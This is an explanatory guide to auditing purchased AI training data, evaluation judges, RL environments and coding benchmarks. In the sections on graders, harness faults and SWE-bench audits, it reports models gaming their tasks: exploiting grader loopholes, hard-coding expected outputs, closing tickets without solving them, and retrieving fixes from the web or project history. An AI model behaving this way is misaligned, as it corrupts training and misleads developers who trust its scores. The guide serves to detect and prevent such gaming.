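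Keystrokes are also becoming easier to fake. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described a program that completed online surveys on its own. It typed its answers one character at a time, with typos and corrections, and passed nearly all the standard questions meant to catch inattentive respondents. Surveys are simpler than expert writing, but the experiment shows that normal-looking typing is weak evidence that a person was at the keyboard.

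Screen monitoring shows which other programs are open, but it misses a chatbot on the annotator's phone. According to Qubit, a tool called Hubstaff takes screenshots of Outlier workers' browsers to check which sites they visit. Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* cites a source familiar with the company's operations who said such systems are meant to ensure accurate payment, not continuous surveillance. A screenshot can still capture a bank balance or a message from a doctor, and the breach at Mercor showed that such images can leak. A vendor can reduce the harm by recording only the task window, deleting the records after the period for disputes, and giving the buyer summaries instead of images.

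### Checking the text itself

Software can find copied work by splitting each answer into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and comparing the sequences in each pair of answers. If two answers contain 120 different sequences between them and have 90 in common, their similarity is 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75. This catches annotators who resubmit old answers or share them with each other. Short answers and answers that quote the same rule may also match without being copied. A batch of 5,000 answers contains about 12.5 million pairs, so if even one honest pair in a million looks copied, the software will flag 12 or 13 of them.

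A chatbot can word the same idea in many ways, so its answers may share few exact phrases. The buyer can look instead for answers that make the same points in the same order. If the buyer's own experts wrote 50 varied answers in the pilot, but the vendor's 50 annotators all structure theirs alike, the buyer has reason to investigate the whole batch. A template in the guidelines could also make the answers alike.

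Developers train text classifiers on examples of human and machine writing to judge whether a single answer was machine-written. The classifiers learn which patterns are more common in each, but they can mistake simple, conventional human prose for machine writing. Liang and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English exam essays by non-native speakers. One document that Cox obtained tells reviewers on the OpenAI projects not to use GPTZero or any other detector because "They are not reliable".

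The reviewers rely on their own judgment instead. Contractors told Cox that the warning signs include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation, such as too many dashes, and very fast work. The document's advice that reviewers consider the overall pattern is sound, but the error rate of people who look for these signs is also unknown. Many people use dashes in their own writing. The vendor should test its reviewers on answers whose origin it knows, as it would test software.

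### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written items and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. How often its flags are right depends on how common machine-written items are. For a delivery of 10,000:

| Machine-written items | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,200 | 300 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 500 | 400 | 475 | 46% |
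| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but its flags are 80% correct when a fifth of the items are machine-written and mostly wrong when only a twentieth are. In the second case, if each item pays $50 and the vendor withholds pay for every flagged item, honest annotators lose 475 × $50 = $23,750. A vendor that succeeds in discouraging AI use therefore has to trust its detector's flags less than before.

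The same detector can still estimate the share of machine-written items in the batch, using the correction for an imperfect inspector. If 500 of 10,000 items are machine-written, it flags 875, or 8.75%, and (8.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) gives the correct share, 5%. But if the buyer wrongly believes the false-alarm rate is 7%, it will calculate 2.4%. The error rates have to come from recent work of the same kind, because a detector tested on last year's chatbots and news articles may do much worse on this year's legal answers.

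Checking several items from each annotator helps separate honest annotators from chatbot users, but it works against honest annotators whose style often triggers the detector. If each of 20 honest items has a 5% chance of a false flag, 64% of honest annotators will get at least one, but only 1.6% will get four or more. Someone who uses a chatbot for 5 of the 20 has an 86% chance of getting at least four. These figures assume that false flags fall evenly on everyone, and they don't. If an honest annotator's style leads the detector to flag 30% of her work, she has an 89% chance of reaching four, and checking more of her items raises that chance.

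A different kind of evidence helps more. Suppose the vendor also checks timing, and this check, independently of the detector, flags 60% of machine-written items and 10% of human-written ones. If 5% of items are machine-written, 83% of the items flagged by both checks are machine-written. However, only 240 of the 500 machine-written items are flagged by both. The vendor also has to make sure that the checks are independent, because an expert who works fast and writes plainly may trigger both.

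A conversation about the work is slower but gives the annotator a chance to clear herself. The interviewer picks a few of her recent items, including some that nobody flagged, and asks why she made particular choices or what would change her mind. A tax lawyer should be able to explain why an exemption doesn't apply, even if her written answer looked robotic. The vendor should hold the interview within days, before the annotator forgets her reasons, use a language she speaks comfortably, and pay her for the time. At 15 minutes each, 875 flags would take almost 220 hours, so a vendor would interview people with several flags rather than ask about every item.

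The document on the OpenAI projects tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the annotator, because cheats would learn what to hide. That risk is real, but one contractor Cox interviewed received only a letter about the "authenticity" of her work, which gives an annotator little to respond to. A vendor can show the annotator the disputed items and accept drafts, notes or an interview as evidence without listing every signal it uses. While the case is open, the vendor can stop sending her new work and withhold the disputed items from the buyer, but still pay her for the items she has finished.

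The buyer should ask how many annotators the vendor investigated, how many it removed, and how many successfully appealed. A vendor that has removed no one may not be checking. If a vendor reports 100 removals and no successful appeals, its detection may be very accurate or its appeals process may not work. The buyer can find out which by reviewing ten of the cases.

Some bad work will escape all of these checks. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose ratings at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. This person may have had a verified account and used no chatbot, in which case identity checks and chatbot detection would not have caught them. Gold items would catch someone who did this all the time, but probably not someone who did it once a week.

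### When AI assistance is acceptable

For many products, the buyer needs a correct item and has little reason to care how the annotator made it. If a model drafts a transcript and a person corrects it against the recording, an inspector can check the result like any other transcript. The same is true when a program suggests boxes around the ships in a satellite image. The buyer should still know about the assistance, because people who correct a draft tend to miss what the draft left out.

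Undisclosed AI use matters most when the product is a human judgment, such as a preference ranking, which is valuable because it records what a person prefers. Suppose 40% of careful people prefer the longer of two answers, and a chatbot prefers it 70% of the time. If 15% of the rankings secretly come from the chatbot, the longer answer gets 44.5% of the votes. If 46% do, it gets 53.8% and wins. The developer then trains its model to write longer answers that most people like less. An inspector can't identify the chatbot's labels, because a person could honestly hold any of the same preferences. The damage is similar when a test compares a model with human experts who secretly used a model for help.

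Another danger is training a model on its own kind of writing. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* cites a Nature paper which found that indiscriminate training on machine-written content can make a model lose information from the original data. It adds that Cox's reporting does not prove that this has happened to OpenAI's models. The finding is about indiscriminate training, whereas developers also train models on synthetic data that they have deliberately produced and filtered, but they can't filter out machine-written work that they believe a person wrote.

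The rules for reviewers on the OpenAI projects forbid even the writing aid Grammarly and AI translation. A total ban is easy to understand and spares the vendor arguments about how much help is too much. But it also excludes, for example, a Brazilian cardiologist who reaches her own diagnosis and wants a program to correct her English, even though the buyer hired her for the diagnosis. When the judgment can be separated from the wording, a better rule would let her write in Portuguese and have the vendor arrange the translation, or let her use a named tool and attach her original text.

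Either arrangement relies on annotators to report what they used. They will do so only if they aren't penalised for honest reports, so the vendor has to pay the agreed rate for work done with permitted, disclosed assistance and reserve dismissal for people who conceal it.

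## Reviewing data with models and with trial training runs

Experts can read only a fraction of a large delivery. An AI model can review every item at little cost, but it makes its own mistakes, which the buyer has to measure. A buyer can also judge a whole dataset by training a model on it and testing that model.

### Scale AI's Archie

In its June post, Scale AI describes a system called Archie, in which AI agents check each annotation against the project's quality rules and human experts review edge cases. One model may check a simple item once, while a complicated item may go to agents that search the web, use tools or debate with each other. Scale refines the agents' instructions automatically by testing them against a set of ideal examples. Other agents estimate whether a chatbot wrote the item and look for unusual behaviour by the annotator. Scale also calculates a quality score for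 the whole dataset, and says this score predicts how much the data will improve a customer's model.

Scale says it requires Archie to match expert reviewers before deployment, but it gives no error rates, no number of items or experts, and no outside test. "Match" could mean that Archie catches as many errors as an expert, or only that its overall accuracy is the same. If most items are correct, Archie could meet the second standard while missing many errors. A buyer should also ask whether Scale measured the match on fresh items or on the examples it used to refine the instructions. A buyer can't answer these questions from the 97% acceptance rate, because it reflects Scale's whole process and the labs' own inspections.

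### Validating a model reviewer

To validate a model reviewer, the buyer's experts judge a random sample of items without seeing the model's verdicts. Suppose a batch contains 10,400 labels. The model reviews all of them and the experts inspect 400:

| Experts' verdict | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Major error | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Minor error | 10 | 4 | 14 |
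| No error | 4 | 368 | 372 |
| **Total** | 18 | 382 | 400 |

The model is right on 95.5% of the items, but it catches only half of the errors, and most of those are minor. Only the split by severity shows that it missed three of the four critical errors. Four is too few for a reliable catch rate, since the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 81%. The buyer can test the model separately on, say, 100 known critical errors from earlier batches, but has to keep them out of the random sample because they would inflate the error rate.

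If the buyer revises the model's instructions after seeing its mistakes, the buyer needs to check the model on a new sample, because rechecking the old one would show only that the model can handle mistakes the instructions already cover. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used GPT-5 to judge whether differently written mathematical answers were equivalent. They inspected 100 random verdicts, added the patterns of error to the instructions, and then inspected a fresh sample. The final 100 verdicts contained no errors, so the true error rate is probably below 3%.

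A reviewer validated on one vendor's work may do much worse on another's, which can badly distort a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case study in which two AI judges graded biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind.

The reason is that both judges were much worse at grading Gemma. Youden's J, a judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For one judge it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the comparison worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. A better method, using separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead, at 14.9 and 13.7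 points. A buyer comparing two vendors should therefore have experts check a sample from each, and distrust the comparison if J is low for either.

### How model judges go wrong

The accuracy of AI judges varies widely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites a 2025 benchmark on which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%. The examples in a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers being judged the same and varied only the balance of accepted and rejected examples shown to the judge. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. When a similar majority were rejections, the judge stayed close to the human consensus.

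The experiment used only one judge and answers from only one model, so other judges may behave differently. But a vendor whose clients accept most of its work could easily build such a lopsided prompt by drawing examples from past projects. Balancing the examples and averaging over several sets removed the inflation, though the judge still made mistakes on individual items.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because judges often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for correlated observations gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5, so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons,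 one system looked significantly better than another only because the calculation ignored shared errors.

Shared errors are a particular problem when annotators secretly use chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, are more likely to err together. If a chatbot wrote a wrong answer and a related model reviews it, the reviewer may accept the mistake as correct. Using a reviewer from another developer is sensible, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that it won't remove the problem.

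They also limit what a system like Archie gains from sending edge cases to people. If the system selects edge cases by the model's own uncertainty, nobody sees the model's confident errors. A second model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" for grading by rubric. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and sending the first judge's difficult cases to a second judge brought only small gains. The buyer should therefore have experts inspect some items that the model passed with high confidence.

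### Combining cheap and trusted review

The experts' sample can correct the model's estimate for the rest of the batch, by the method described earlier for a cheap inspector and a reliable one. Suppose the model flags 4% of the 10,000 labels that the experts did not inspect. In the sample of 400, the experts found errors in 7% of labels and the model flagged 4.5%, so the corrected estimate is:

4% + (7% − 4.5%) = 6.5%

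Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the estimate, which can be written as:

variance = p × (1 − p) ÷ n + (d − b²) ÷ m

Here p is the share of labels the model flags, n is the number only the model reviewed, and m is the number the experts checked. The disagreement rate, d, is the share of the experts' sample on which they and the model differ, and b is the difference between the error rates they find in that sample. In the example, d is 18 ÷ 400 = 4.5% and b is 2.5%, which makes the estimate 6.5% ± 2.1 points. The experts' sample alone gives 7% ± 2.5 points, and matching the smaller margin without the model would require them to inspect about 570 labels, or about 170 more. Running the model on a million more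 labels would barely narrow the margin, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 18 disagreements.

Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the same data gives 6.0% ± 3.3 points, a wider margin than the experts get without the model. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than that formula.

Using separate error rates for flagged and passed labels refines the estimate. In the sample, 14 of the 18 flagged labels were wrong (78%), as were 14 of the 382 that passed (3.7%). Applying these rates to the other 10,000 labels, of which 4% were flagged, gives an error rate of 4% × 78% + 96% × 3.7% = 6.6%, with a margin of about 2.0 points.

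The correction is valid only if the experts' items are a random sample of the same batch and the experts are right about them. The buyer also has to use the same version of the model and the same instructions throughout the review, and must not have tuned the instructions on the experts' sample.

The sample also has to be large enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human-labelled items, citing earlier research in which the method sometimes did worse than the human labels alone when there were very few labels. Fifteen items would be far too few for a batch like this one, since they would contain only about one error.

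The model's flags can also help repair the batch. If the experts check the 400 flagged labels, they should find about 310 errors. Roughly 350 errors would remain among the 9,600 unflagged labels, including most of the critical errors if the sample is representative. Correcting the errors found would improve the batch at a modest cost, but the buyer still could not treat it as clean.

### Confident learning

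A buyer can also look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) developed a method for this called confident learning. It needs no trusted labels, only a classifier trained on the delivered ones. For the harmful-answer order it would work like this:

1. Split the data into five parts. Train the classifier on four of them and have it predict the labels of the fifth, then rotate until every answer has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
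2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gives it on the answers that carry it. These averages are the thresholds, say 0.80 for "harmful" and 0.95 for "harmless".
3. Look for answers whose probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold. An answer marked harmless is a suspect if the classifier gives it a 0.85 chance of being harmful, but not if it gives it 0.60.
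4. Count the answers for each combination of given and likely label, and scale the counts to estimate how common each kind of mistake is.
5. Rank the suspects by how little probability the classifier gives their current labels, then remove them or send them to an expert.

Setting a threshold for each label allows for a classifier that is habitually more confident about one label than another.

Later in 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used the method on ten widely used test sets and asked people to check the labels it flagged. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets, and at least 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

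They could only say "at least" because nobody had checked the labels the method didn't flag. Suppose it flags 600 labels in a batch of 10,000, and experts find that half of those are wrong. The method has flagged 6% of the batch, but the confirmed error rate is 3%, and if the method missed another 500 errors, the true rate is 8%. The counts in step 4 give an estimate of the error rate, but its accuracy depends on the classifier. If every annotator marked joking threats as harmless, the classifier would learn the same rule and wouldn't flag those labels.

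Similar methods exist for preference rankings. Developers train a reward model on these rankings to score answers, then use its scores to train the main model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sorted pairs of answers by a measure of preference strength and reversed the labels of the weakest 20%. A reward model trained on the result did better on held-out pairs, which is good evidence that many of those labels were wrong. But reversing a group of labels corrects more than it spoils if slightly over half of them are wrong, so the result doesn't show that 20% of the dataset was wrong.

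Other estimates are much higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, at 38.97%. It acknowledges that preferences are subjective and that ambiguous questions produce more disagreement, so a buyer should not read this figure as the share of labels that annotators got wrong.

### Designing a trial training run

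In a trial run, the buyer trains three copies of one model, each on a different dataset of the same size: the vendor's data, data the buyer trusts, and a half-and-half mixture. The buyer uses the same amount of computing for each copy and evaluates them all on the same tests, which contain no training items. The results for the mixture show whether the vendor's data can replace some of the expensive trusted data without making the model worse.

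If possible, the vendor's annotators and the trusted experts should label the same questions. Otherwise, a model trained on the vendor's data might score higher only because the vendor's questions are more like those in the test. The test's answers also need to be correct, or a model could score higher by learning the annotators' mistakes.

Training involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees the items, so the buyer should repeat each run with several random seeds. Suppose five runs on trusted data average 74.0% on the test and five on vendor data average 72.8%, with a standard deviation of one point between seeds. The difference is 1.2 ± 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. With ten runs of each, the margin would shrink to about 0.9 points, and the same difference would be convincing. These margins cover only chance in training, and a small test adds more uncertainty.

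A comparison between two datasets can depend on the training settings, even when the runs are repeated with different random seeds. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used three seeds to train a small language model on two versions of a text dataset, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The original version did better at one learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate.

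One remedy is to tune the settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would in a full training run, but this takes many more runs. Wang and colleagues found that a very small learning rate gave more reliable rankings. With that rate, the ranking of 23 datasets on a 125-million-parameter model correlated above 0.95 with the ranking on a tuned 1-billion-parameter model. They studied the raw text used for early training, so a buyer of preference data or expert answers would have to check that the method also works for those kinds of data.

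### What bad labels do to a trained model

Zhu and Kang measured how errors in training data affect models that turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 items from a public dataset, found that 372 (62%) were wrong, and corrected those by hand. They then trained five models on the original items and, separately, on the corrected ones, and tested them on a set that other people had corrected. Training on the original items gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy.

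Earlier studies had concluded that reinforcement learning against known answers was surprisingly tolerant of errors. In one, a model trained on mathematical answers that were supposedly all wrong came within 5% of the same model trained on right ones. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those answers and found that 8 were correct. They then removed the correct answers they could find, which made up 16.4% of the set. Training on the rest gave 9.0% lower accuracy than training on clean data.

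The model trained on those wrong answers also earned 149% more reward during training than the one trained on right answers. The same base model had produced the wrong answers, so they were easy for it to reproduce. If annotators copy from a chatbot, a developer that trains a related model on their work could also see a misleadingly high training reward. The buyer should judge a trial by the held-out test, not the training reward.

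Preference data appears to tolerate more errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed a random 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained four reward models on each. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the reward model kept at least 90% of its best accuracy. But random guessing between two answers is right half the time, so these percentages understate the effect of the errors. In the worst case, the model kept 78.9% of its best accuracy, which would reduce a peak accuracy of 65% to 51%, close to guessing.

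A trial that looks only at accuracy could miss a very high rate of random errors. Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on the altered labels became less confident, giving the better answer a probability closer to 50%. A buyer can record this probability alongside accuracy.

Real annotators' mistakes are not random, however. *CleanRM* (2026) points out, for example, that annotators who value emotional validation may favour a comforting answer even when another is better. Experiments with random reversals are weak evidence of how much damage such systematic errors do.

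Human review of preference data can improve the trained model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways to prepare such data and found that adding unchecked pairs to a starting dataset gave almost no gain. Human curation gave the largest gain, 2.3 points over a reward model trained on the starting dataset alone.

### What a trial can miss

A trial training run can miss bad labels if the buyer tests the resulting model on only one benchmark. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a quarter of the labels in a preference dataset with random ones and trained a reward model on the result. The model's average score hardly changed on RM-Bench, going from 0.654 to 0.655, but fell from 0.843 to 0.804 on RewardBench.

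Although the average on RM-Bench was unchanged, its safety score fell from 0.873 to 0.839. That fall could be chance, because each result comes from a single seed, and the safety score rose to 0.919 in the run where half the labels were instead moved up or down one step on the preference scale. The runs with 50% and 75% random labels are stronger evidence of real damage, because the averages on both benchmarks kept falling.

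Rare harmful items are even easier to miss. Suppose 15 of 5,000 training labels teach a model to help fraudsters, and the trained model then helps with one fraud request in five. If 1% of the test questions concern fraud, the model's average score falls by 0.2 points, much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. A separate test of 200 fraud requests would produce about 40 harmful answers and make the problem obvious. But the buyer has to think of fraud before it can write that test, so it still needs people to read some of the data.

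## Checking tasks that are scored automatically

A model in training may attempt the same task hundreds of times, so one faulty grader can do far more damage than one wrong label. Buyers of RL environments and benchmark tasks therefore have to inspect the grader as carefully as the task.

A grader can accept an attempt that did not do the task (a false pass) or reject one that did (a false failure). In a benchmark, false passes raise a model's score and false failures lower it. In training, a false pass rewards the model for exploiting a loophole, and the damage is greatest on hard tasks. Suppose a model attempts a task 128 times and 2 attempts pass through an exploit. If another 30 pass by doing the task, about 6% of the rewarded attempts are exploits. If only 1 does, the share is two-thirds, and training mostly reinforces the exploit.

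### Prices and pass rates

Barber and Denain's 18 interviewees still worried most about reward hacking, even though models had become better at avoiding it over the previous year. One founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations".

Most of the reported tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though rare, complex software tasks cost $20,000. The simulated software can cost far more, at about $20,000 for a copy of an ordinary website and around $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. A buyer may need them for tasks it uses as a benchmark, because a rival could otherwise train its model on the same tasks.

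Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a broken task can waste much more than its purchase price. If a buyer pays $500 each for 1,000 tasks and 30% are broken, it wastes $150,000 on the tasks and $720,000 on computing.

Several interviewees wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of producing no success in 64 attempts, and an 8% chance in 128. A buyer that rejects every task with no success in 64 attempts will therefore discard some good ones. But a task with no successes may be impossible, and more attempts by the same model won't establish whether it is.

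### Six checks before acceptance

Suppose a buyer has ordered tasks set in a copy of an expenses system. In one task, the model must file a claim for a trip to Lyon and leave out the alcohol. The grader checks for a submitted claim totalling €412.

The buyer starts by running the vendor's reference solution on its own computers. If the grader rejects the solution, the buyer returns the task to the vendor. The buyer should repeat the run many times, since a grader that fails at random 5% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs. Passing this check is only weak evidence of quality. In the coding benchmarks discussed below, the reference solutions are real bug fixes that already pass the tests, yet auditors still found hundreds of faulty tasks.

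Next, the buyer tests the grader with attempts that ought to fail. The grader should reject an empty attempt, in which the model does nothing. The buyer then tries a claim that includes a €15 bottle of wine and omits a €15 lunch. The total is still €412, so the grader passes it, which reveals a loophole. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Cognition makes this kind of testing part of its own benchmark. The person who writes each task imitates a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to pass with a bad solution, and an AI agent looks for other loopholes.

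The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check that the scoring doesn't wrongly fail it. In the expenses task, this could be a claim that lists two taxi rides separately where the reference combines them. For tasks with partial credit, the author writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separate them.

Invisible Technologies, a vendor, uses models to attack its graders at a claimed cost of $0.50 to $2.00 per environment. It also claims that simpler automatic checks catch about 60% of bad submissions and that only 10–20% of all submissions reach a human reviewer. The company publishes no data to support these figures. A buyer can still ask any vendor for the list of attacks it tried and the loopholes it closed.

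An expert then solves the task blind, seeing only what the model will see. If the grader rejects a claim that the expert considers correct, the instructions may have left something out, such as the cost centre. A reviewer who has read the reference solution can easily overlook such a gap. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a real task based on a bug report about a software setting that had no effect. To pass, a model had to add a warning whose exact wording the software's maintainers had agreed in a discussion the model could not see. Blind solving is expensive, so the buyer might reserve it for a random sample and for every task that no model passes.

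The fourth check is to run several models many times on each task. If all of them always fail, the task may be impossible. If all of them always pass, it may be easy or the grader may accept anything. A weak model that beats a strong one by a wide margin may have found a shortcut. Comparing results across tasks or benchmarks can also reveal shortcuts. The model developer Poolside became suspicious when a training run gained 20% on one coding benchmark over a weekend but not on others. The model had found the reference solutions in the project history that came with the tasks, according to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*.

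Scores don't show how the model got them, so somebody has to read transcripts, the full records of what the model saw and did. Some passes may be exploits, and some failures may be good work that the grader rejected. If 10% of passes are exploits, a random sample of 30 passes will include at least one 96% of the time. Cognition's staff read hundreds of transcripts before reporting one model's score. Their *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* lists software dependencies among the problems they fixed.

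A model can read the transcripts that people don't. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching reward hacking in programming tasks and found that a model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that extra hidden tests added little. People still need to check some of the transcripts that any model reviewer clears.

Finally, the buyer tests whether the environment resets properly and works under heavy use. It can file a claim, reset the system and compare every record with a fresh copy. It can also run the reference solutions one at a time and then 500 at once. If the pass rate falls from 99% to 90% when they run together, the environment will mis-score good attempts during training.

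### Faults in the surrounding software

One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers offer useless, buggy copies of websites. Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes the consequences in a guest post for the newsletter Latent Space. Her subject is the harness, the software in which the model acts and receives its score. She sorts the faults by what the model learns from them:

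- **Stale data.** A simulated sales system shows old records when it is busy. The model acts sensibly on what it sees, gets a bad score and learns to avoid the correct procedure.
- **Reward hacks.** A grader checks only whether tests pass. The model writes the expected outputs into its code without fixing the bug.
- **False resolutions.** A customer-service task rewards closing the ticket, so the model closes it while the customer still has the problem.
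- **Incomplete resets.** Records left by one attempt change the score of the next.
- **Silent timeouts.** A slow request returns a default value instead of an error, and the model never learns to try again.

She also warns about test data that is cleaner than real data, rewards rounded so coarsely that a mediocre attempt scores the same as an excellent one, and buttons that don't exist in the real product. She advises matching the load of real use, so if the product normally handles 200 requests a second, the harness should handle 200 without errors. This requires some bookkeeping. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, the research organisation CAIS gave every task the same processors, memory and time limit, and cleared out the simulated computers after each batch.

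Auriel W's rule of thumb is that the developer should fix the harness before blaming the model if the environment causes failures more than 5% of the time. She bases this on reading thousands of transcripts, not on an experiment. By the rule of three, 60 runs in a row without an environment fault suggest a rate below 5%, if the runs resemble real training. Long tasks make the limit hard to meet. If each action has a 0.1% chance of triggering a fault, a task of 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one fault.

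The percentage also counts all faults equally. A developer can discard an attempt if the environment visibly crashes, but if the environment silently returns old data, the attempt enters training with a wrong score. Auriel W would rather lose an attempt than train on a corrupted one, so a buyer could reasonably tolerate more crashes than silent errors.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a set of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the bug is fixed and the rest of the code still works.

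In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 experienced developers to screen 1,699 problems from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 for gaps in the bug report and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3, or reported another serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

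The screening still missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that the report did not request. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

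OpenAI chose problems that o3, a strong model, often failed. Problems with unfair tests are more common in that group, so the 59.4% error rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. o3 passed those reliably, so their tests must accept some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones.

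One reason so many faults survived three reviewers may be the poor quality of the original pool. If 65% of the problems were faulty and each reviewer independently caught half of the faulty ones, one in eight faulty problems would get past all three. If the reviewers also rejected no good problems, about 19% of the remaining problems would be faulty.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, which would have left little more to measure. But models have scored above 83.6%. Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools, put the leading models at 80–95% in September 2026.

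Prior exposure to the problems may explain part of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that the option might have been added in a particular version of the software, which it must have learned in training. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three developers about the problems. Every model could reproduce some of the fixes or problem texts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including its line numbers, from the problem's ID alone.

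### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had launched the previous September. Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) called the benchmark "contamination-resistant", and its makers claimed on the *SWE-Bench Pro* project page that people had verified every task and given it enough context to be solvable. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

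OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before seeing the automatic analysis, and they counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true share could be higher.

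The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 249 tasks that the engineers called broken had all been impossible, a perfect model could have passed only the other 482, or 65.9%. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so the model must have passed at least 105 of those 249.

Some of the faulty tasks had tests lenient enough to pass an incomplete fix. The engineers named poor test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents put the share at 4.1%. Even if the model passed all 69 and every sound task, it must also have passed at least 36 whose main fault was something else, such as an overly strict test or a missing requirement. It may have guessed the missing detail from the surrounding code, been trained on the answer, or looked it up during the test.

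Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports direct evidence that models looked up answers. The coding company Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, using a model that read each transcript without knowing whether the attempt had passed. The auditing model judged that in 63% of the successes, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out, usually from the web and sometimes from the project history stored with the task. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

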